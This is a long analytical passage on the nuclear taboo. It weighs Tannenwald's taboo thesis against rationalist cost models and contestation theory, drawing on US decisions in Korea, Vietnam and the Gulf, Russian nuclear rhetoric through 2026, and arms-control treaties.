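Dulles complained about the taboo in a classified meeting, to colleagues who already agreed with him that it was a nuisance. He had nothing to gain by inventing it, so the sceptics' reply that politicians like to sound moral does not explain his complaint. The complaint is good evidence that a taboo existed outside the meeting, but it is no evidence that Dulles felt it himself.

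People are likely to talk about a taboo most while they are still arguing about the norm. Tannenwald expects a very strong taboo to become an unspoken assumption. The 1950s records therefore document a young and disputed norm well, but silence in later records is weak evidence for or against a taboo.

### Did anyone have to make the line?

A rationalist would say that much of this history isn't needed to account for the restraint, because Schelling had already explained why "no nuclear weapons" is a natural place to stop. On this view, states hold back because that limit is a convenient focal point, and the moral language attached to it doesn't cause the restraint.

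Tannenwald replies that focal points are not natural and depend on politics, culture and who the actors are. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not always exist. When engineers made nuclear bombs small enough for the battlefield, governments could have drawn the line elsewhere, for example between small weapons and large ones, and Dulles spent years promoting something close to that. The US government's resistance to the nuclear line suggests that it was not obvious. The view that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves won only after a struggle with the view that a weapon is as good or bad as its use.

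This reply is strong on how the line began but weaker on why it has lasted, because a self-interested government may respect a line others drew simply because everyone now expects it to. Tannenwald concedes that once each superpower could destroy the other, their self-interest became a primary reason the taboo grew stronger.

One of her best examples has the same difficulty. In 1977 and 1978 the United States planned to build the neutron bomb, which produced less blast and heat than other nuclear weapons but more radiation. After protests, President Carter shelved the plan, although the bomb was hardly more inhumane than the warheads the country already had. Tannenwald thinks only a taboo can explain the reaction. But opponents feared that the weapon would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, and someone who valued the line only as a focal point would have feared that too.

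The political scientist Scott Sagan calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition" rather than a taboo, and thinks it rests on prudence and fear of setting a precedent. He and Tannenwald agree that a taboo can survive a violation, while a single violation can easily destroy a tradition. The taboo on the sexual abuse of children, for example, did not weaken when people learned how many Catholic priests had broken it. Tannenwald argues that a nuclear attack by terrorists might similarly deepen the revulsion against nuclear weapons, provided that other states refused to respond with their own.

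She then retreats from much of this claim. A nuclear attack would be public, the community of states is small, and it has few ways to contain a violation, so she thinks even a limited use could legitimise others. By the test they both accept, which nobody has run, the nuclear taboo may be closer to what Sagan calls a tradition than its name suggests.

### Belief or fear of disapproval

The largest gap in the theory is that it leaves unclear whose belief restrains a state. Tannenwald says that Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the taboo, and she thinks Nixon probably did not either. They held back partly because using nuclear weapons would have outraged other people. By contrast, Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had played no part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that using them was neither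 militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible but accepts that he thought nuclear use was wrong. She calls restraint based on other people's reactions instrumental and restraint based on a leader's own moral belief substantive, and treats them as weaker and stronger forms of one taboo.

The difference between fearing disapproval and believing an act is wrong matters a great deal if the gains from breaking a prohibition grow. In the repeated game described earlier, a government with a d of 0.8 broke its agreement once the temptation T rose above 11. If it also expected public outrage to reduce its payoff by 4 in the year of the breach, it would wait until T rose above 15. Disapproval therefore delays the breach, but the government still decides by comparing gains and losses. A government that believed the act was wrong might refuse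 even at a T of 50, or at least would not decide by this calculation.

Rationalists cannot simply claim the first kind for themselves, though, because there is no outrage to fear unless many people actually hold the belief. Eisenhower could calculate, but he was calculating the effects of other people's moral conviction, and constructivists have a better explanation of where that conviction came from.

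This kind of restraint depends on a public that can find out what its government does and punish it, so Tannenwald treats non-democracies as an open question. The official promises she reports don't settle it, because states tend to make them when their conventional forces are strong. The Soviet Union, with its large army, pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia withdrew the pledge in 1993 when its army was weaker. India made the same promise in 1999, and Pakistan, the weaker side, declined to join it. A rationalist would have predicted all of this. Disapproval also does little to restrain a government that can act in secret, and governments can often build things in secret.

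The clearest sign that a leader believed in the norm would be restraint that went against the leader's own interests and that outsiders could neither see nor reward. McNamara comes close to this, since he said he privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, while official policy relied on the threat to do so. But he also thought the weapons had little military use, so even in his case it is hard to know how much moral conviction shaped his advice.

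## The view that norms stay open to argument, and what the three views predict

Dulles tried to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons and failed. A government that wants to do something forbidden can instead accept the prohibition and argue that it does not cover this case, or that some other duty matters more. Scholars of contestation think that such arguments never end and that what a norm forbids at any moment depends on who has been winning them.

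In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about their research, Larkin and Goddard (2025) say they think people live among many norms, some of which conflict. Even a leader who cares only about morality may have to choose between the rule against nuclear weapons and the duty to limit deaths, if someone argues that one small nuclear strike would kill fewer people than continued conventional fighting. By contrast, the simplest view of nuclear norms, as they describe it, is that people learn a single rule against using the weapons and then obey it.

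The normative view partly accepts this idea. Tannenwald and the political scientist Richard Price wrote in 1996 that taboos are "contested norms-in-process" that people only sometimes take for granted. But Tannenwald expects argument to fade as a taboo grows strong, while contestation scholars expect it to return whenever someone has a reason to question the taboo.

### What earlier research merged and left out

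Goddard and Larkin accuse recent research on nuclear non-use, much of it based on opinion surveys, of two errors.

The first is to treat fear of retaliation as one cause when it contains two, the damage retaliation would do (cost) and the enemy's belief that it would come (credibility). The Eisenhower administration threatened to answer aggression with a massive attack. Critics accepted that the attack would do great damage but doubted that the United States would launch it, because in a crisis the policy would have left the country to choose between surrender and suicide. They wanted more flexible options that a president might actually use. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, thought such doubts hardly mattered, because the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation would deter any state.

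The other error is to ignore that norms stay open to argument. Researchers have distinguished two moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons: a taboo on the weapons themselves, and noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not aim at civilians and must keep unintended civilian deaths in proportion to the military objective. The two reasons do not always apply to the same weapon. After the First World War, defenders of poison gas argued that it killed fewer people than high explosive, but its association with poison still made it look illegitimate. Both explanations of non-use still treat norms as fixed rules that constrain people from outside.

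Goddard and Larkin add a process they call competitive moral reasoning, in which people draw on different norms and compete to show that their own applies. Some are sincere, as the Catholic bishops who condemned nuclear deterrence in the 1980s seem to have been. Others choose whichever norm suits their plans. When the US Air Force and Navy quarrelled over nuclear strategy in 1949, they sought support in Congress by appealing to the protection of civilians and to retaliation in self-defence. Sincere or not, such arguments win allies and make some positions hard to defend in public.

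### Five predictions about one weapon

Goddard and Larkin then ask what each explanation implies for precise nuclear weapons of low explosive power. The American B61-12 bomb, for example, has four yield settings, from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and its guided tail may bring it within five metres of the target. The land-based Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead and has a typical error of 120 to 200 metres. They cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. The estimate assumes the warheads explode in the air, which limits fallout. Goddard and Larkin also warn that any nuclear weapon would devastate a crowded city.

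If the damage nuclear weapons cause has held leaders back, such weapons make nuclear use more likely, because a leader may expect little or no retaliation for a small strike. General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, asked himself in a 2017 interview whether real precision would make the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be."

If credibility has held leaders back, the same small weapons make nuclear use less likely, because an enemy will take the threat more seriously. This argument now guides American policy. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review will recommend more "rationally employable, limited options". Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of defence policy, said a president would probably refuse to launch the large weapons. An opinion column in The Korea Times, *Tactical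 nukes are a gateway drug to Armageddon* (2026), quotes him saying that an enemy has "got to believe there's some sense in which we would use" the weapons. Under both the cost and credibility arguments, a president would be more willing to use a small weapon, but the arguments differ on whether an enemy who knew this would avoid provoking its use.

If the taboo has held leaders back, more precise nuclear weapons should not make them more willing to use one, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear. President Kennedy said in 1962 that whoever resorts to nuclear weapons "moves into a whole new world". The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy takes the same position today in *Nuclear War Cannot Be "Managed"*, arguing that "tactical" is a military label with no legal or moral significance.

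If concern for civilians has held leaders back, more precise weapons weaken that restraint. Sagan and the lawyer Allen Weiner argue that the United States could aim its least powerful nuclear weapons at military targets without breaking international law. In *Too Brutal for War*, an experiment on American attitudes to military strikes, people reacted strongly to the type of weapon but still made trade-offs, so neither moral explanation fits public attitudes perfectly.

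On the contestation view, the use of nuclear weapons could become more or less likely, depending on which argument wins. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the movement behind the 2017 treaty that declares the weapons illegal, calls them "the most destructive, inhumane and indiscriminate weapons ever created". This may strengthen the stigma, but it also lets an advocate of precise nuclear weapons reply that anyone who objects to indiscriminate killing should welcome them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made a similar reply to the Catholic bishops in the 1980s. If enough people accept this argument, the campaign's own words may help replace the moral line between nuclear and conventional weapons with one between precise and imprecise weapons.

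A prediction that use may rise or fall is hard to refute. Goddard and Larkin acknowledge that their account leaves the link between norms and outcomes indeterminate. Proponents of the view therefore need to specify which arguments succeed, and when.

### A norm as a cost

The three views also predict different things when the gain from breaking a ban rises. In the repeated game described earlier, T is the gain from breaking the agreement alone, R is the yearly payoff when both states keep it, and P is the yearly payoff when both break it. The two states keep the agreement if d, the weight they give to next year's payoff, is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

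The simplest way to add a norm is to make the offender pay a cost k once, in the year of the breach. The cost could be foreign condemnation, protest at home or a guilty conscience. T then becomes T − k, and the condition becomes

d ≥ (T − k − R)/(T − k − P).

With R at 3, P at 1 and k at 4, the thresholds are as follows:

| Gain from breaking (T) | Lowest d without the norm | Lowest d with the norm |
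|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | any d |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.979 |

When T is 5, the norm is decisive because breaking the agreement would bring less than keeping it, even in the first year. The norm still makes a large difference when T is 9 but almost none when T is 21, because the penalty stays the same size while the gain from breaking the agreement grows.

For a government with a d of 0.8, the tipping point is 11 without a norm and rises by one for each unit of k. Restraint at a T of 101 would require a k of 90, so condemnation would have to grow as fast as the gain. It might sometimes do so, since people may be angrier about a breach that brings the offender more power, but they may also hesitate to punish a state that has just become much stronger.

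A lasting penalty restrains a government more than a single one, because future losses count too. If the government expected to lose 4 every year forever, its tipping point would rise to 31, against 15 for a single loss of 4. Restraint is weaker when the penalty depends on discovery. With an even chance that nobody finds out, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2, and the threshold at a T of 9 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The rival's punishment also depends on discovery, so secrecy weakens restraint more than these figures show.

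### A norm as a closed option

Someone who believes an act is wrong may not weigh its wrongness against what they would gain from it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI systems, distinguishes treating a norm as a price from holding it as a norm in the full sense, and the distinction applies equally to governments. Someone who treats a norm as a price will break it when the gain is large enough, whereas someone who holds it in the full sense does not count the gain as a reason for breaking it, so no gain can be large enough. For example, a person who keeps a friend's secret in this way does not consider what it would sell for.

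In the game, this removes breaking the agreement from the government's choices, so the government never compares T with anything, whether T is 9 or 9,000.

The option may still open for other reasons. Baum and colleagues note that one norm can yield to another, as when someone breaks a confidence to prevent serious harm. Scholars of the nuclear taboo disagree about whether a taboo allows exceptions. Harald Müller holds that it allows none, which would mean that a state willing to use nuclear weapons to survive has no taboo against them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery compare the nuclear taboo to the taboo on killing, which people think they may break in fear for their own lives. If they are right, the nuclear taboo can be real and still fail in the gravest crisis, when a government can most easily claim self-defence.

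The norm can also fail if people redescribe the act. Goddard and Larkin report research by Simon Pratt on how drones and precise weapons unsettled the norm against assassination. Once governments could strike an individual accurately and at little risk to themselves, supporters called this "targeted killing", justified it as self-defence against terrorism, and said it spared civilians. A leader could approve the strikes while still believing that assassination was unthinkable.

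The other danger is a leader who never shared the norm. Suppose that governments change every four years and each change carries a 5 percent chance of bringing such a leader to power. The chance that none arrives in 80 years, or 20 changes, is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. It would be about 82 percent if the risk per change were 1 percent, and about 12 percent if the risk were 10 percent. If a ban depended on two governments, each facing the 5 percent risk, the chance that neither gets such a leader would be about 13 percent.

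These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats changes of government as independent, although schools, officials and voters may keep producing leaders with similar beliefs. It also counts only how often leaders who do not share the norm take office, and such a leader may still obey it, as Eisenhower did with the nuclear taboo. Leaders who do not share the norm decide as the cost model describes. A rising T therefore has no effect on leaders who hold the norm, but it makes a breach more likely once someone who does not hold it takes office.

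### A norm as an argument

On the contestation view, governments have a stronger motive to look for an exception as the gain from breaking a ban rises, but they can break it without ruinous opposition only if others accept the exception.

The same arithmetic can represent part of this view. Suppose k is 10 when everyone condemns the breach and d is 0.8, so the tipping point is 21. At a T of 18, the government holds back. It then persuades half of those whose opinion matters that its case is special, and the expected penalty, k, falls to 5. The tipping point drops to 16 and the government breaks the ban, although T has not changed and everyone still professes the norm. A rationalist may see this as the same model with a variable k. A contestation scholar would reply that k depended on the outcome of the argument. Arguments may also persuade the government itself, which a penalty imposed by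 others does not capture.

During its war in Ukraine, Russia sought an exception to the norm against using nuclear weapons and failed to get it accepted. As Podvig (2026) recounts in *The limits of nuclear threats*, Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". In the autumn of 2022, with its army retreating, Russia announced the annexation of the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to protect them "with all available forces and means". Podvig reads this as an attempt to make the loss of those regions count as a threat to the state's existence. Most of the world, including Russia's allies, did not recognise the annexation. The leaders of China and India spoke publicly against any nuclear use, and in November the G20 declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Under the same pressure, Russia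 affirmed in a statement that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

The exception was narrow enough for other governments to hold Russia to it, as the contestation view predicts. But a government weighing only its own interests might also have backed down to avoid offending China and India, and nobody outside the Russian leadership knows whether it was considering a strike. The episode is therefore not enough to support Podvig's conclusion that it showed nuclear weapons to be "essentially unusable".

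Russia has since tried to widen the exception. It revised its policy in November 2024 to cover "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. In November 2026, as Ta Nea reported in *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026), Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, argued in a law journal that the policy permits a preventive nuclear strike if an attack, even a conventional one, endangers the state's existence or causes unacceptable damage. He also said Moscow would first assess whether its response was proportionate. Proportionality is a term from the laws of war, and he would not need it if he thought the norm had no force.

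Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, find that a norm is likely to weaken when challengers attack its core claims, but tends to stay robust when they dispute only how it applies, provided that this dispute does not become permanent. Medvedev disputes how the norm applies, so by this test his article alone does little harm. A series of ever wider exceptions could do more. In the book's recent cases, challengers moved on to attacking norms themselves when they thought international institutions treated them unfairly, while in the older cases the challengers' power mattered more. A ban that some states saw as a way to keep others behind would therefore be vulnerable even if the gain from breaking it stayed the same.

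### Observations that would separate the three views

All three views can explain a ban that nobody has yet wanted to break. They disagree about what happens when someone does.

| What to look for | Norm as a cost | Norm as a closed option | Norm as an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain rises sharply | Breaches begin once it exceeds the penalty by enough | Believers do not change course | Governments claim more exceptions and act on those that others accept |
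| A breach could stay secret | Breaches become more common | Believers still refrain | Breaches become more common, unless leaders must also convince themselves |
| A new leader faces the same gain and penalties | Little changes | Restraint may end at once | Restraint ends if the leader can win support for an exception |
| Officials discuss a breach in private | They list disapproval among the drawbacks | They refuse to assess the idea, or nobody raises it | They look for a definition or a rival duty that would permit it |
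| Another state has broken the ban | Others follow if it paid little | Others condemn it and refrain | Others follow if they accepted its excuse |

Looking at what happens in secret is the best way to test the cost model against the closed option, but it is also the hardest, because historians rarely learn of breaches that stayed secret. Evidence of them sometimes comes from archives opened decades later or from inspectors' findings after a regime has fallen.

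The order of events matters most in testing the argument model. Almost every government that breaks a rule offers a reason, and a reason found after the decision does little to explain it. Better evidence would be a case in which a government wanted to act but held back because it failed to persuade others, or acted only after persuading them. Russia failed to persuade others in 2022, but it may never have wanted to act.

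People in the same government may hold the norm differently. A president may weigh the outrage that breaking it would cause, while an adviser refuses to discuss the option and a lawyer drafts the exception. It is then useful to ask whose view prevailed once the gain from breaking the norm became large, but historians can ask this only about cases where breaking it would have brought a real advantage.

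## What held leaders back from using nuclear weapons

In Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf in 1991, the United States fought an enemy without nuclear weapons and had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation from anyone else. Tannenwald chose these wars for that reason and studied each through archives, memoirs and interviews. She argues that a taboo held leaders back, so the evidence she reports against that view deserves particular weight.

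### Korea under Truman

Chinese troops entered the Korean War at the end of November 1950, and the American-led army faced defeat or withdrawal. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but could do little harm to the United States. American military leaders believed they would need atomic weapons to attack the airfields and bases in Manchuria.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, nevertheless advised against using the bomb in Korea, and their reasons were mostly military. The stockpile was small, they wanted to keep it for Europe, and they saw few good targets in Korea. They also worried that if the bomb failed to decide the battle, enemies would fear it less afterwards. These reasons are almost enough to explain their advice without a taboo.

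Officials also counted the outrage they expected abroad as a disadvantage of using the bomb. One State Department official warned that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, world opinion would react very differently, because the bomb was seen as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was "under active consideration", the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

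Truman's reluctance seems to have gone further. After dropping the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely scarring it, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam. Truman refused to use one. He later recalled that he "could not bring myself to order the slaughter of 25,000,000". But in the same passage he said that he could not order a third world war, which expresses a fear of consequences. And in April 1951 Washington gave General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the country. Truman had therefore not ruled out nuclear weapons altogether, and his restraint looks more like a strong moral aversion that left room for an exception.

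Tannenwald also questions whether the military reasons were purely military. Officers who favoured using the bomb thought Korea had suitable targets, and officers who opposed it thought there were none. Few took a mixed position, such as wanting to use the bomb but regretting the lack of targets. A Johns Hopkins University research group reported many "large targets of opportunity" in March 1951, but found almost no troops trained to fight alongside nuclear weapons. Exercises that autumn confirmed how hard it was to find large masses of enemy soldiers in time. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's distaste for the bomb had slowed the planning for battlefield use, so that the army's unreadiness was partly an effect of the norm. That may be right, but the pattern of opinions does not establish it, because officers who first concluded that the targets were poor would also have opposed use.

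### Korea under Eisenhower

By 1953 the United States had 1,187 warheads, up from 250 in 1949, so a shortage of weapons no longer explained its restraint. Eisenhower wanted to end the stalemate in Korea, and his National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons seven times that spring. He suggested the area around Kaesong as a good target and told his sceptical military advisers to judge the weapon only by its military advantages and disadvantages.

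Public opinion was the main obstacle. Dulles told the council in March that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", a remark the government kept secret until 1996. Even so, in May the council approved a plan to attack China the following year if the peace talks broke down. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then strike them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms within weeks, for its own reasons.

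The administration behaved as if the norm were one drawback to weigh among others. Disapproval at first delayed the decision, but impatience then began to outweigh it. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo gained time, and she grants that the outcome owed much to luck. Approving a contingency plan did not commit Eisenhower to carrying it out, and nobody knows whether he would have. He wrote in his memoirs that he was ready to, and that he would not be limited by "any world-wide gentleman's agreement".

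Tannenwald found little evidence in the Korean War records for one rival explanation, that officials feared setting a precedent by showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable. Some officials wanted to show that they were. General Kenneth Nichols, a leading promoter of the weapons in the Pentagon, urged a nuclear attack in late 1952 to demonstrate that the United States would use anything in its arsenal.

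### Vietnam under Johnson

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1988 that a nuclear campaign might have killed fewer people than the war did, and that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played little part in the decision not to use them. His later account does not show what officials expected from nuclear weapons during the war.

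The best rationalist explanation is fear of a wider war. American leaders thought that invading North Vietnam, or using nuclear weapons there, might bring in China, and that defeating China might require more nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs considered the danger smaller. They advised in March 1964 that nuclear attacks had a "far greater probability" of stopping a Chinese offensive than conventional ones. Military opinion was therefore less hostile to nuclear weapons than in 1950, although this advice concerned a war with China, not the war in Vietnam.

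Civilian officials described the idea quite differently. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in November 1964 that he "could not imagine a case" for considering nuclear weapons. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson that using them against China would lead to accusations that the United States used them only on non-white people. In 1967 an aide listed seven ways to speed up the war, the last of which was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with small nuclear weapons. He called that option "virtually unthinkable".

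In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners still refused, and Cohen concluded that the taboo was against detonating a nuclear explosive in anger at all. Concern for civilians cannot explain their refusal, since his hypothetical had removed the extra harm. A focal point could, because a rule of "no nuclear weapons" applies however much damage a weapon does. However, Cohen was trying to sell the idea, which gave him a motive to blame prejudice.

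Johnson himself does not seem to have considered nuclear weapons ruled out. In early 1968, North Vietnamese forces besieged an American marine garrison at Khe Sanh, and Johnson repeatedly asked his generals for assurance that they could hold it with conventional forces. He did not want to face a decision on nuclear weapons, and he seems to have thought that losing the garrison might force one on him. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

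### Vietnam under Nixon

Nixon inherited the war from Johnson but did not share his reluctance. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides prepared a plan called Duck Hook for a massive attack on North Vietnam. It included bombing, mining, a ground invasion and possibly nuclear strikes on the passes along the main supply route. A separate, more secret study examined using nuclear weapons on the railways to China. After large protests against the war that October, Nixon cancelled the plan.

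Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons restrained Nixon, and that he would probably have used small ones if he could have done it secretly, just as he secretly bombed Cambodia. If so, his case fits the cost model well, since the model predicts more breaches when they can be kept secret. But Duck Hook is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons than it looks, because the crowds were protesting against the war as a whole and Nixon cancelled the conventional parts of the plan too. The participants' accounts also conflict. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered nuclear use four times as president, once to end the Vietnam War, and Kissinger replied that the government had never considered it in any concrete crisis.

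Comparing Johnson with Nixon is more informative than looking at Duck Hook alone. If restraint had depended only on the convictions of Johnson and his advisers, it should have been in danger as soon as Nixon took office. It survived, probably because many people in the country and in Nixon's own bureaucracy held the convictions he lacked.

### The Gulf in 1991

Iraq had the world's fourth largest army, and American planners worried about heavy casualties, especially if Iraq used chemical weapons. The desert suited small nuclear weapons because troops were massed, installations were buried and few civilians lived nearby. Some press reports at the time suggested that in certain circumstances using these weapons would kill fewer people on both sides than winning with conventional ones.

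Senior American officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons in the Gulf War. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Richard Cheney, "Let's not even think about nukes." In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. In public his officials kept hinting that he might, a policy Secretary of State James Baker later called "calculated ambiguity". A president who only wanted to appear moral would have done the opposite, renouncing nuclear weapons in public while keeping the option in private. Bush's decision is therefore some of the best evidence that a president had stopped treating nuclear weapons as an option.

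A rationalist can answer that the United States expected to win without nuclear weapons, so T, the gain from using them, was small. Powell's memoir supports this. He had a small group work out nuclear options anyway, and it found that seriously damaging one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. Tannenwald replies that "we did not need them" already treats nuclear weapons as a last resort, which is what needs explaining, and that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma against nuclear ones. Both points are fair, but together they make the Gulf War a much weaker test of the taboo than Korea.

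In 1991, the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, said of using nuclear weapons that "we just don't do things like that", according to an official whom Tannenwald interviewed. This is almost exactly the wording she gives in her test for a real taboo. But she did the interview in 1992, years before she published the test, so the Gulf case may have helped shape it.

Scholars who study how norms are contested would notice that much the same proposal came back in every war. Gavin wanted battlefield nuclear weapons in Korea, Cohen offered discriminating ones for Vietnam, and in 1991 a few advocates promoted "micronukes" that would spare civilians. A settled norm should have ended these proposals, but each was received worse than the last. In 1953 a president agreed with Gavin, while in 1991 the few public advocates were dismissed as cranks.

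### A tradition, weaker than a taboo

The political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He thinks that leaders hold back largely because the weapons' horrifying effects would ruin the reputation of whoever used them, and that each crisis that passes without their use strengthens the expectation that the next will too. Paul accepts that this is a norm but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word, since nuclear states keep doctrines that allow first use and their leaders have seriously considered it.

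Paul's account fits much of the evidence from Korea and Vietnam, where a council approved a plan, a general convened a study group and a president asked for options. It fits Cohen's audience and Bush's private decision less well. The difference matters in practice because a leader can decide to sacrifice a reputation. In the repeated game, Paul's tradition is a penalty k that has grown over the decades, but a large enough gain would still exceed it.

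None of the other explanations covers every case either. Poor military usefulness counts heavily in 1950 and 1991 but less in 1953, when the Joint Chiefs thought atomic weapons would be "highly advantageous" outside Korea. Allied opinion mattered in Korea and again in the Gulf, where a nuclear threat could have broken up the coalition. Worry about precedent became important only in the 1960s, when policymakers began to fear that more states would get the bomb. Tannenwald takes this unevenness as a reason to look for a cause common to all the cases. But restraint can have different causes in different wars, as Preczewski (2016) concluded in *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. He applied four theories to American policy and found that none dominated throughout the Cold War. He also found that norms affected decisions about possessing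 nuclear weapons differently from decisions about using them.

### Only crises that ended without use

Every nuclear crisis since 1945 has ended without a nuclear attack, so nobody can compare crises in which restraint held with crises in which it failed. Tannenwald includes Hiroshima as her case of use. The bomb had no stigma then, but it was also new, and the United States was fighting a world war that had already destroyed cities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the taboo.

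The unbroken record of non-use is also weaker evidence of strong restraint than it seems. Suppose each crisis carries a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear use if restraint is strong and a 5 percent chance if it is weak. The chance of getting through ten crises without nuclear use would then be 95 percent under strong restraint and 60 percent under weak restraint. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of strong restraint at only 61 percent after ten such crises, and 72 percent after twenty.

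The record of some crises may be even less informative. If a nuclear attack over Cuba in 1962 had grown into a general war, there might be few historians left to write about it, so those able to study the crisis would find that it ended peacefully, however dangerous it had been. This problem is much smaller for Korea in 1953, because historians would have survived a nuclear attack there and recorded it. This is another reason to give more weight to wars in which retaliation was unlikely than to confrontations between superpowers.

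Which wars are available to study also depends on the enemy's choices. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked the forces of nuclear powers, perhaps because they expected those powers to hold back. Governments that were less confident may have avoided such wars or settled early, so the hardest tests of the taboo may never have taken place. The United States fought all three wars, so they don't show whether the taboo would restrain a dictatorship.

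### The taboo in late 2026

Tannenwald has become less confident in the nuclear taboo. Her 1999 article described it as gaining strength, but in 2018 she published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called *The Vanishing Nuclear Taboo?*, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 she asked in *Foreign Policy* whether using nuclear weapons was still taboo. Some critics, citing surveys, doubt that the American public ever held the taboo as firmly as she supposed.

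Russian officials have kept testing how far they can go in their statements about nuclear weapons. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after its failed attempt in 2022 to stretch the exception in its doctrine. Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026) quotes a November 2026 article in which Medvedev gave the reason as "the lack of a direct necessity". That reason is about consequences and does not suggest that an attack would be wrong. Medvedev's article also argued from duty. According to NDTV's *Russia's Medvedev Warns Of "Nuclear Attack" As Moscow's Satellite Plans Raise Alarm* (2026), he wrote that Russia has in some situations "the obligation to use nuclear weapons". He was setting a rival duty against the norm, much as the contestation view predicts.

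Medvedev has little direct power and habitually makes threats. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) notes that a week earlier, Trump, Putin and Xi had signed a declaration reaffirming that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. Someone who thinks a single strike would not start a nuclear war can agree with both Medvedev's threat and the declaration.

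Most non-nuclear states have backed a much broader prohibition. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons. Its supporters hoped to stigmatise the weapons first and eliminate them later. By late 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The parties make up 38 percent of the 197 states that may join, which is above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip, but this one has not tipped. Fifty states joined in the treaty's first three years and only 25 in the next six. The nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the allies that rely on their protection. All nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges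 nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. No member had nuclear weapons when it joined, so a rationalist would say that they gave up little by joining.

The conference's president was Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, a country that dismantled its own nuclear weapons. He said it "defies credibility" that states could keep such weapons forever and never use them. In his view, a taboo on use cannot last without a ban on possession.

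New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving those weapons without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. The latest conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, as did the two before it.

Countries still refrain from nuclear testing, but openly on the condition that others do too. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* names nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In late 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes how his officials failed to make clear whether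 he meant explosions. The experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) objected that testing would weaken the US advantage, because other countries would test too and learn what the United States already knew.

Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mikhail Ulyanov, reasoned the same way in September 2026. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that he urged the nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria on testing and repeated that Russia would respond proportionately to an American test. This kind of bargain depends on whether each side can tell if the other is cheating. Some accuse China of secret tests, and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to detect such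 tests.

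## Experiments on people offered a gain for breaking a norm

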